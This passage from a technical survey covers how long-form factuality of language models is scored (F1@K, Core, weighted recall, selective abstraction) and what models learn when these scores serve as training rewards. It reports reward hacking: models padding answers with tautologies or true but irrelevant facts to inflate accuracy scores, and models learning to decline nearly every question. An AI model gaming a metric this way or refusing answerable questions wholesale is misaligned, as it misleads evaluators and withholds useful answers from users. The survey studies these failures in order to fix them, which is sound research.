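Wan and colleagues object that taking K from the evaluator's own output is circular, and that F1@K doesn't penalize an answer for running far beyond K. Their alternative gives each answer its own K′, the number of claims that human annotators think an evaluator should extract from it. Recall then falls whether S is above or below K′:

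recall = 2/(1 + exp(γ|S − K′|))

The setting γ controls how fast the score falls. The score is useful for testing whether an evaluator finds the right claims, which is one of the benchmark's purposes. It doesn't measure omissions, though, because K′ comes from the answer itself. Answer A has one claim, so its K′ is 1 and it scores a perfect 1. B misses its K′ by one and C misses by eight, so for any positive γ the ranking is A, B, C, as it was under average accuracy.

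### Recall when the facts are supplied

Recall is easy to measure if someone decides in advance what the answer must contain. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) give a model a list of claims and an instruction such as "write a biography". In the full version of the task, the model must include every claim on the list and add no others. Recall is the share of the listed claims that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's claims that the list supports. K is the length of the list.

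The benchmark has six tasks of this kind, with average lists of between 12.5 and 50.5 claims. It has two more in which the model may select from the list, and there the researchers measure only precision. These are the averages for some of the models on the six full tasks:

| Model | F1 | Answers with no omission or addition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 16.3% |
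| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 27.9% |
| PIC-LM (8B) | 91.0% | 28.0% |

These models are now old, but even the best of them left out or added something in more than 70% of answers, although the prompt contained every fact needed. The share of perfect answers depends heavily on length. GPT-4o's F1 was similar for biographies with about 50 listed claims (91.9%) and simple explanations with about 12 (93.9%), but only 7.7% of the biographies were perfect, compared with 47.3% of the explanations.

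Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low average comes mainly from one task that asks for text containing deliberately false claims, such as a biography that credits Oscar Wilde with Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. It scored 1% on that task because it usually refused to write the text. The score counts these refusals as failures because it measures agreement with the list rather than factual accuracy.

The researchers trained their own model, PIC-LM, from Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned it on examples in this format, then randomly dropped claims from some of the lists and trained the model to prefer the answer that matched the list it was given. PIC-LM gained 22 points and slightly overtook GPT-4o, so a small model can learn to follow a list of facts closely.

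A perfect F1 still doesn't guarantee a good answer. He and colleagues pasted the listed claims together, with nothing omitted or added. A separate language model then rated how well the results followed the instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pasted lists averaged 2.01, while answers from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which had a much lower F1, averaged 3.75.

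## Which claims make an answer informative?

Suppose two biographies of the chemist each make four claims, all true. The first says that she was a person, a scientist and a chemist, and that she worked in chemistry. The second says that she was a chemist, came from Lyon, developed a widely used dye and taught at a university. Almost any reader would learn more from the second, but both get the same average accuracy, per-claim score and F1@K, because all three scores depend only on S and T.

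The number of true claims is a weak measure of how informative an answer is, because a model can raise it by repeating itself, stating the obvious, drifting off topic or staying vague. Researchers have proposed remedies for each of these faults.

### Repeated and obvious claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how easily a model can exploit repetition. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for an ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami, and the answer got a FActScore of 81.5%. They then asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about him, repeated several times in different words. They report a score of 100% for the reply, which called Rami a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league.

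Their remedy, Core, comes between splitting an answer into claims and checking them:

1. A small language model tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, since splitters sometimes produce claims that the text never made.
2. The model also compares every pair of claims. If one implies the other, Core can keep only one of them.
3. Another model estimates how probable each claim is, given a list of statements that are true of almost any subject. For biographies the list has nine entries, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "somebody knows X". A claim with probability P gets a weight of −log P, so a claim that is 90% probable gets about 0.1 and one that is 1% probable gets 4.6. Core drops claims that simply follow from the list.
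4. An optimizer picks the set of claims with the highest total weight that contains no overlapping pair. A minimum share of the set must also have passed the test in step 1.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences saying that Adil Rami is a professional football player, a center-forward and part of a football squad. The splitter turns them into nine claims, three of which are "Adil Rami is a football player". Eight of the nine are true, so the accuracy is 89%. Core keeps four claims, which say that Rami is a professional, a football player, a center-forward and a member of a football squad. He isn't a center-forward, so the accuracy falls to 75%. The four claims still overlap somewhat, since a center-forward is a football player.

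The weights also discourage a model from covering every possibility. Suppose an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, and the splitter produces one claim for each side and one that combines them. If all claims had equal weight, Core would keep the two separate claims, and one of them would be true. But the combined claim is so improbable that it outweighs the other two together, so Core keeps it instead and the answer scores 0.

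To test Core, the researchers trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write bad text. Some versions learned to write obvious statements, from examples such as "Song Kang won't live forever", and others learned to restate one fact in many ways. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with Core. The medical scores come from SAFE and the others from FActScore.

| Text | Biographies | Geography | Medicine |
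|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 → 49.6 | 79.9 → 78.3 | 83.4 → 71.3 |
| Mistral, obvious | 83.0 → 36.2 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 83.6 → 4.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 → 21.9 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 87.3 → 1.8 |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2 → 0.7 | 75.8 → 1.7 | 49.5 → 0.0 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 → 5.4 | 80.7 → 1.2 | 39.5 → 0.1 |

GPT-2's obvious statements about people scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies without Core, but the ordinary text scored highest in every column once Core was applied. The ordinary text's score fell by less than five points on biographies and geography, so Core makes little difference there unless a model is padding its answers. The 12-point drop on medicine is harder to interpret because it could come from padding in the ordinary answers or from mistakes by Core.

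In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with Core.

Core also undoes the padding in the earlier example, where 40 obvious truths raised answer C's average accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9. If Core removes all 40, C's average accuracy, per-claim score and F1@20 return to their original values. But Core changes only which claims count, so an evaluator who then divides S by T still ranks the one-sentence answer A first. Core keeps A's claim, "She was a chemist", because it doesn't follow from the list of obvious statements. Core can also hide an error. "X is famous" is on the list, so if a biography wrongly calls an obscure chemist famous, Core removes the claim without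 lowering the biography's score.

### Claims that don't address the request

A claim can be new, specific and true but still irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues call such claims filler. They found filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies for every model that wrote at length, including the original one. (Training can make this worse if the reward ignores relevance.)

When a language model filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the Alpaca-Fact requests. The filter removed about a fifth of the original model's supported claims on Alpaca-Fact, reducing the average from 19.9 to 15.9.

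The real amount of filler is probably smaller than what the filter removed. In a human audit, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, counting only claims on which both annotators agreed. Because nearly half of the removed claims were relevant, Amatya and colleagues treat the drops in precision as upper bounds.

### Weighting facts by importance

Relevant claims can still differ greatly in importance. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a score changes when an answer gets the main point wrong. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then make two altered copies of every answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact falsified. In one falsified copy, Geronimo belongs to the Sioux instead of the Apache.

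For questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the originals and 82.8% for the copies that left out the main point. The falsified copies averaged 76.6%, only six points below the originals, although they gave the wrong answer to the question.

The researchers then had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important. Accuracy on the vital claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the main point was false, but like any precision score, it barely changed when the main point was missing. Recall of vital facts, which GPT-4o had drawn from source documents, fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the main point was missing.

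The labels helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies. Falsifying the main point in these answers lowered vital accuracy by seven points and the ordinary FActScore by five. GPT-4o labeled about 11 of 29 claims per open-ended answer as vital, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues note that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, accomplishments or birthplace matters most in a biography.

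In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer give every expected fact a numerical weight instead of a label. They build the list of facts as follows:

1. A search retrieves documents about the prompt, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for the LongFact benchmark.
2. A language model extracts short facts from each passage, and a clustering step merges near-duplicates.
3. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r), meaning how directly it helps answer the prompt, and for salience (s), meaning how central it is to the topic.
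4. The evaluator ranks the facts by importance and can drop those at the bottom.

The formulas are:

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

recall = covered facts / all reference facts

weighted recall = total importance of covered facts / total importance of all reference facts

The settings α and β control how much relevance and salience count. A fact is covered if the answer states or clearly implies it. Precision is still S/T, with the retrieved documents as evidence.

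To apply this to the chemist, suppose that the list has five facts, that α and β are both 1, and that the answers cover the facts marked "yes":

| Reference fact | r | s | Importance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | yes | yes | yes |
| She developed a widely used dye | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | no | yes | no |
| She taught at a university | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | no | yes | yes |
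| She came from Lyon | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | no | no | yes |
| She kept bees | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | no | no | yes |
| **Recall** | | | | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Weighted recall** | | | | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

C covers more facts than B, but B has the higher weighted recall because C leaves out the dye. That omission would not affect F1@K. D and E score 0 on both measures.

The researchers tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a set of varied writing requests. These are the results for three of the models, in percent, with all facts weighted equally:

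| Model | Biographies: precision | Recall | LongFact: precision | Recall | LongForm: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 44.4 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

The paper concludes that models do better on precision than on recall. All six models did so on biographies and LongForm, but three of them had higher recall than precision on LongFact. Making more claims also had limited benefits. On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower.

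The researchers ranked the facts by importance and found that models covered the top few more reliably than the full list. Many of the omissions that lower plain recall may therefore be minor.

The low scores probably reflect the retrieved documents as well as the models. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of only 8.0% on biographies here, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% for the same model with web search as evidence. The reference lists were also short, averaging 11.4 facts per biography. If the search misses an important fact, an answer isn't penalized for omitting it.

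*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that a weighted list is still a flat list of separate facts, with one extra number for each. It can't represent order or grouping. An answer that includes every step of a recipe, but in the wrong order, could have perfect weighted recall.

### Replacing an uncertain detail with a vaguer one

Vagueness is harder to judge than repetition, because a vague claim is sometimes the best a model can honestly offer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* proposes selective abstraction to limit the kind of detail loss seen in Piché and colleagues' models. This method makes a claim vaguer only when the model is unsure of it, and measures how much information is lost.

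The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each one. For every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of more general versions, each implied by the one before, and states its confidence in those too. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. Finally, it rewrites the answer from the claims that remain.

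To measure information, the researchers count how many entities a claim could describe. If N is the number of entities of that type in Wikidata and n is the number that fit the claim, then

information = 1 − log n / log N

Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so the claim "born in London" scores 0.39 for informativeness. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, and "is a person" fits everyone and scores 0.

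Here is how the method could treat the chemist's date of birth, using invented confidences and a database of 10 million people:

| Version | Confidence | People who fit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on March 3, 1920 | 40% | 80 | 0.73 |
| Born in 1920 | 85% | 30,000 | 0.36 |
| Born in the 20th century | 99% | 3,000,000 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 80%, the answer gives the year and keeps about half of the information in the exact date. With a threshold of 90%, it gives only the century and keeps a tenth. Deleting the uncertain date would lose all of that information at either threshold.

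An answer's retained information is the total information in its edited claims divided by the total in its original claims. This measure doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, so an invented date counts as much as a real one. Losing information can therefore improve an answer, and the measure is useful only alongside an error rate.

The researchers tested six open models on 36 biography prompts from FActScore and 76 LongFact prompts about particular objects. They compared selective abstraction with deleting every claim below the threshold. The table gives the error rate in percent, averaged over all levels of retained information.

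| Model | Biographies: deletion | Abstraction | LongFact: deletion | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3 | 44.3 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5 | 61.6 | 42.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 48.3 | 38.6 | 27.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 61.0 | 51.0 | 32.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 57.8 | 49.0 | 20.9 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2 | 40.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 |

Abstraction did better in all 12 comparisons, improving by an average of 17% on biographies and 14% on LongFact. Telling a model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty, or to revise its own answer, worked less well. Those methods had error rates about 9 to 12 points higher on average at the same level of retained information.

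The sample outputs show how much depends on the threshold. An answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak had an error rate of 26%. A threshold of 90% cut this to 14% and kept 83% of the information, which seems worthwhile. A biography of the film director George Cukor needed a threshold of 98% to bring its error rate down from 70% to 17%. The resulting version, which ended with the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult," kept only 18% of the information.

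The models were also far too confident. In a biography of the football player Darrius Heyward-Bey, 46% of the claims were unsupported even with a threshold of 95%, so a threshold does not guarantee that level of accuracy. The researchers suggest using a set of checked answers to choose the threshold, which kept the average error rate close to the target in their tests.

### Who decides what matters?

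The remedies can rank claims differently. Core and the Wikidata measure favor claims that fit few people, while *Beyond Precision* favors claims that are central to the topic. "She kept bees" is probably rarer than "She was a chemist", so Core could give it more weight and the Wikidata measure could score it as more informative, although it has the lowest importance in the table above. For someone who has never heard of her, her profession is the most useful fact.

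Each remedy also needs further judgments from language models, any of which can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that replacing the model Core uses to detect overlap hardly changed the scores (a correlation of at least 0.98). This suggests the scores are consistent, but similar models can make the same mistakes. The method in *Beyond Precision* has more steps, from retrieval and extraction to ratings and coverage, and an error at any step can affect the final score.

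Even a perfect judge would need to know who is asking. If a genealogist rated the chemist's birthplace 5 for both relevance and salience, its importance would rise from 1 to 2. B's weighted recall would fall to 0.70 and C's would rise to 0.73, putting C first. Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open because the right ones would depend on users' preferences and perhaps on the topic.

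## What do models learn when these scores are the training reward?

Publishing the number of claims beside an average accuracy helps readers, but a training algorithm receives only the score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, this can lead to reward hacking, in which answers that score well without being useful become common, even if the original model seldom wrote anything like them.

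Many algorithms compare each answer's score with the average score of its group. Suppose a model writes all five biographies of the chemist, and the reward is average accuracy, with 0 for declining. The group's average is 0.54, so training makes A, B and C more likely and D and E less likely, which is mostly an improvement. But once the model stops writing answers like D and E, the average rises to 0.9. C is then below average, so training makes it less likely, even though it contains 32 true claims.

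### Ranking pairs by average accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models on average accuracy without running into this problem. They had a small Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. For every two biographies of the same person, they marked the one with the higher FActScore as better, then trained on these pairs with DPO. A second version, which needed no outside source, turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of those answers that gave the most common one.

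These are the results for Llama 2 7B on 59 other people:

| Version | True claims | False claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on pairs | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| Pairs ranked by model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

The FActScore version made more true claims and fewer false ones. A likely reason is that the training answers were all short paragraphs, so a higher S/T usually meant fewer errors rather than less text. The algorithm also worked from a fixed set of answers and never scored what the model wrote later, so it couldn't reinforce new ways to game the score.

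Human raters confirmed the improvement for a Llama 1 model, whose accuracy they found rose from 58.2% to 84.6% with training. But Tian and colleagues noticed simpler sentences and a less conversational style after training, and in one example the facts were accurate but not in chronological order.

### A reward for accuracy, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which first appeared as a preprint in August 2025, scored new answers throughout training. They first had to make VeriScore faster, cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. Their reward is

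reward = S/(T + 1) + d × log(1 + S) + r × W

W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights d and r control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Here is what the first two terms do to the five biographies:

| Answer | Average accuracy | S/(T + 1) | With detail, d = 0.01 | With detail, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
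| A (1 true, 0 false) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| B (9 true, 1 false) | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| C (32 true, 8 false) | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| D (declines) | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (0 true, 10 false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also acts like one extra false claim in every answer. That hurts short answers most, so A drops from first place to third. By the same algebra as before, adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term if the claim's probability of being true is above S/(T + 1), which is only 50% for A but 78% for C. Declining still scores no better than making ten fabricated claims.

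Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the three terms. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | True claims | False claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
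| Accuracy and detail (d = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (r = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (d = 0.01, r = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (d = 0.1, r = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The accuracy term alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o chose the original model's answers over the trained model's more often than not. Adding the detail term improved both factuality measures, but GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers even less often. The researchers read these answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

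In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The formula rewards this. With one true claim about Wildes, the accuracy term is 0.50. Adding 20 true claims about immigration law raises it to 21/22, or 0.95. With r = 0.1, the relevance term could reduce that gain by at most 0.1.

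Even so, that small term raised the preference rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so when their accuracy is similar, a bonus of 0.1 can determine which one training reinforces. The researchers chose this version, without the detail term, as their main model.

No human raters checked the results. Training and testing used different models as checkers, but both checkers followed the VeriScore procedure, so some of its blind spots could also affect the final scores.

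### A reward that produced short answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found that models' answers became brief. Their reward for a long answer is 1 if a reference text supports every claim and 0 otherwise. For general-knowledge questions, they don't give the model the reference text. They also subtract up to 0.2 from the reward for a lack of detail, and another 0.2 for formatting errors.

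That penalty is small compared with the risk of adding claims. Suppose each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing. A one-claim answer that gets the full penalty for thinness has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A ten-claim answer with no penalty passes about 35% of the time, so its expected reward is about 0.35. The longer answer does better only if each claim is more than about 97.5% likely to pass.

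The table shows how training changed the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The counts of true and false claims are calculated from the published accuracy and number of claims.

| Test | Claim accuracy | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Biographies | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

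On biographies, the trained model was better in every respect, even though it declined about 30% of the prompts. On LongFact, it made six fewer true claims and about two fewer false ones, which is worthwhile only if the error penalty λ is above about 3.2. When the model answered questions about a supplied text, the number of true claims fell by nearly half, even though the text contained the facts.

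Wang and colleagues describe the brief, uninformative answers as reward hacking and tried two other remedies. One gave a bonus when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's, but it didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. Answers became longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. It counted false claims as well as true ones, so a model could raise its reward by making things up.

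### Why one model padded and the other cut

Adding a claim that is probably true can raise one reward and lower the other. If an answer has ten true claims and the model adds an eleventh that is 95% likely to be true, the expected reward under S/(T + 1) rises from 0.909 to 0.913. Under the all-or-nothing rule, before any adjustment for detail, it falls from 1 to 0.95.

The evidence used to check claims also matters. VeriScore searches the web, where it can find support for almost any well-known fact, including facts about immigration law in an answer about an attorney. Wang and colleagues checked claims against a particular text, which probably wouldn't include unrelated facts, so padding an answer with them was risky. The studies also used different models and prompts, and neither tested this explanation directly.

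Chen and colleagues' own preparatory steps, however, suggest that training for average accuracy makes a model write less. Before reinforcement learning, they had the model write ten answers to each prompt and trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision (plain S/T). Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of true claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they trained a DPO model for comparison, they used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, because otherwise the more accurate answer tended to be shorter and the model learned to write much less. Piché and colleagues compared average accuracy with their per-claim score as training objectives and found that the per-claim score did better.

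Another way to discourage both habits is to reward particular facts instead of the number of claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, does this with a checklist for each prompt. The original model answers the prompt eight times, and a checker compares the claims with Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor facts, form the checklist. During training, a recall term rewards covering the list, a precision term penalizes contradicting it, and a truthfulness term averages a small model's estimates of how likely each claim in the answer is to be true.

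These are results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The last column comes from LongFact and shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the original.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Preferred on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
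| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Training on the truthfulness term alone, which estimates average accuracy, nearly halved recall on LongWiki. It had little effect on the other two tests of recall, but the judge still preferred the original model's answers. Training on the checklist alone slightly lowered precision. Training on both made the model more accurate without reducing coverage. True statements about an unrelated subject don't help cover the checklist, although they can still raise the truthfulness term. The checklist is also limited to facts that the original model mentioned in one of its eight attempts.

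### Five methods on the same model

Published gains are hard to compare because each paper uses its own model, prompts and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of five methods and tested the results in the same way. FLAME trains the model on pairs of answers ranked by S/T. FactAlign treats an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's average, and also labels each sentence. KnowRL and FAITH use short questions with known answers and give some credit for declining. The fifth is Chen and colleagues' method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

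The biography results below use their relevance filter, so only relevant claims count as supported. The last column gives overall accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Version | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20 | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.6 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.416 |
| FLAME | 9.7 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 0.424 |
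| FactAlign | 10.4 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 0.435 |
| KnowRL | 10.0 | 0.237 | 0.291 | 0.403 |
| FactGRPO | 9.0 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 0.231 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.036 | 0.170 |

Only two gains over the original model were statistically significant. FactGRPO raised F1@20 by 0.017, but this gain is not significant if K is 23 instead of 20. FAITH raised precision with answers that contained only 0.4 supported claims on average.

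FAITH's short answers may come from its imitation stage rather than its reward. Before reinforcement learning, the method trains the model to imitate short reference answers, and this step cut the average biography from 274 words to three. The average was still three words after reinforcement learning. The large falls in TruthfulQA accuracy for FAITH and FactGRPO were also present after the imitation stage.

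The clearest evidence of a faulty reward comes from FactGRPO. Its reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which the model already made before training. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it wasn't sure it had any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The accuracy term gave this answer 0.93. For a little-known humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and got 0.84. A plain "I don't know" would have scored 0 both times.

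Those answers came from a first run without the relevance term. The researchers repeated the training with the term and found no measurable benefit. The judge preferred the new answers about a third of the time, which added only 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

This is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' full method, though. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In a test that followed the original setup, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, versus 21.2 in the published results. The reward hardly rose during training, so we can't tell from this run what happens when a model fully optimizes it.

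The comparison is also limited because the researchers trained each method only once, on one model, and with less computing than the original papers used. They also had to replace some components that the original authors hadn't released. When they tested FactAlign's published model, its precision was 0.730, compared with 0.675 for its base model. The results therefore show that these gains are hard to reproduce, but don't rule them out.

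### Learning to decline everything

On short questions, the reward can be the marking scheme with an error penalty of λ. The best policy is then to answer only when the chance of being correct is above the target accuracy, λ/(1 + λ). But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that learns by trial and error may never learn this policy.

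Suppose the model answers a question with probability a and is right with probability p when it does. Its expected score is a × [(1 + λ)p − λ]. Training changes a indirectly, by adjusting an internal number v, where a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The strength of the push from the reward is therefore

a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ]

Training usually also includes an anchor, a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior. The strength of its pull on v is

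β × a(1 − a) × (v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the original value of v and β is the anchor's weight. Both expressions contain a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000. Once a model has almost stopped answering, it rarely gets a chance to earn points for a right answer, and the anchor is too weak to bring it back.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this collapse:

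- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- Declining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.
- The same internal machinery controls the decision for easy and hard questions, so learning to decline the hard ones also affects the easy ones.

The invented test of 100 questions from earlier meets the first condition if λ is 4, but not if λ is 1.

From the outside, the collapse can look like progress, since the average reward rises from below zero to zero as the model stops answering.

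The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions, and tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these 500 questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, and it kept falling. Yet when forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000.

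A 7B model also nearly stopped answering within ten steps. It barely answered anything for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the easy questions. The researchers had built the question mixtures to meet the first condition. They had also limited the model's first word to a choice between answering and refusing, so the results might differ with free-form refusals.

Amatya and colleagues saw a similar collapse with KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below two thirds. In four of their runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the time. A fifth run, which started with imitation and used a lower learning rate, kept refusals at about 0.2%.

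Accuracy on attempted questions can rise even when a model gives fewer right answers, as happened with KnowRL's published model. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

Credit for declining doesn't always end this way. For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong one, so declining gives a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is below 10%. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. But declining depended on the prompt. In a separate test, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction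 out of the test prompts, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions.

Che and colleagues' solution is to make the model answer every question in training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

2 × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The first term is necessary because, without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right could score more by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and hides answers below it. With this reward, the 7B model ended up answering 98% of the questions, with an accuracy of 94%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, and they didn't test whether a model could learn to state it in words.

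### Following a stated target

A model trained with a fixed penalty learns only one level of caution. Kalai and colleagues want models to adjust their caution to whatever penalty the prompt states. An earlier attempt to train a single model to do this, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed. The model made about as many errors at each of the many targets stated in the prompts.

In October 2026, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of this failure to a step in the training algorithm. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a model attempts a question eight times, declining twice and giving six wrong answers:

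| | Target 0.5 (λ = 1) | Target 0.9 (λ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Declining, after subtracting the average | +0.75 | +6.75 |
| Wrong answer, after subtracting the average | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Declining, after also dividing | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer, after also dividing | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Dividing makes the two columns identical, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training. The same is true of any group with only two different rewards. Groups that mixed right answers, wrong answers and refusals would preserve some of the difference, but they were rare and became rarer during training.

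He and colleagues therefore leave out the division. But the penalty then grows without limit as the target ρ* approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training. Multiplying every reward by 1 − ρ* fixes this. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ* and a wrong one loses ρ*, which leaves the best decision unchanged. However, when the researchers used these smaller rewards from the start, the model didn't learn to tell the targets apart. Their method, RLEC, starts with the full penalties and gradually moves to the smaller ones.

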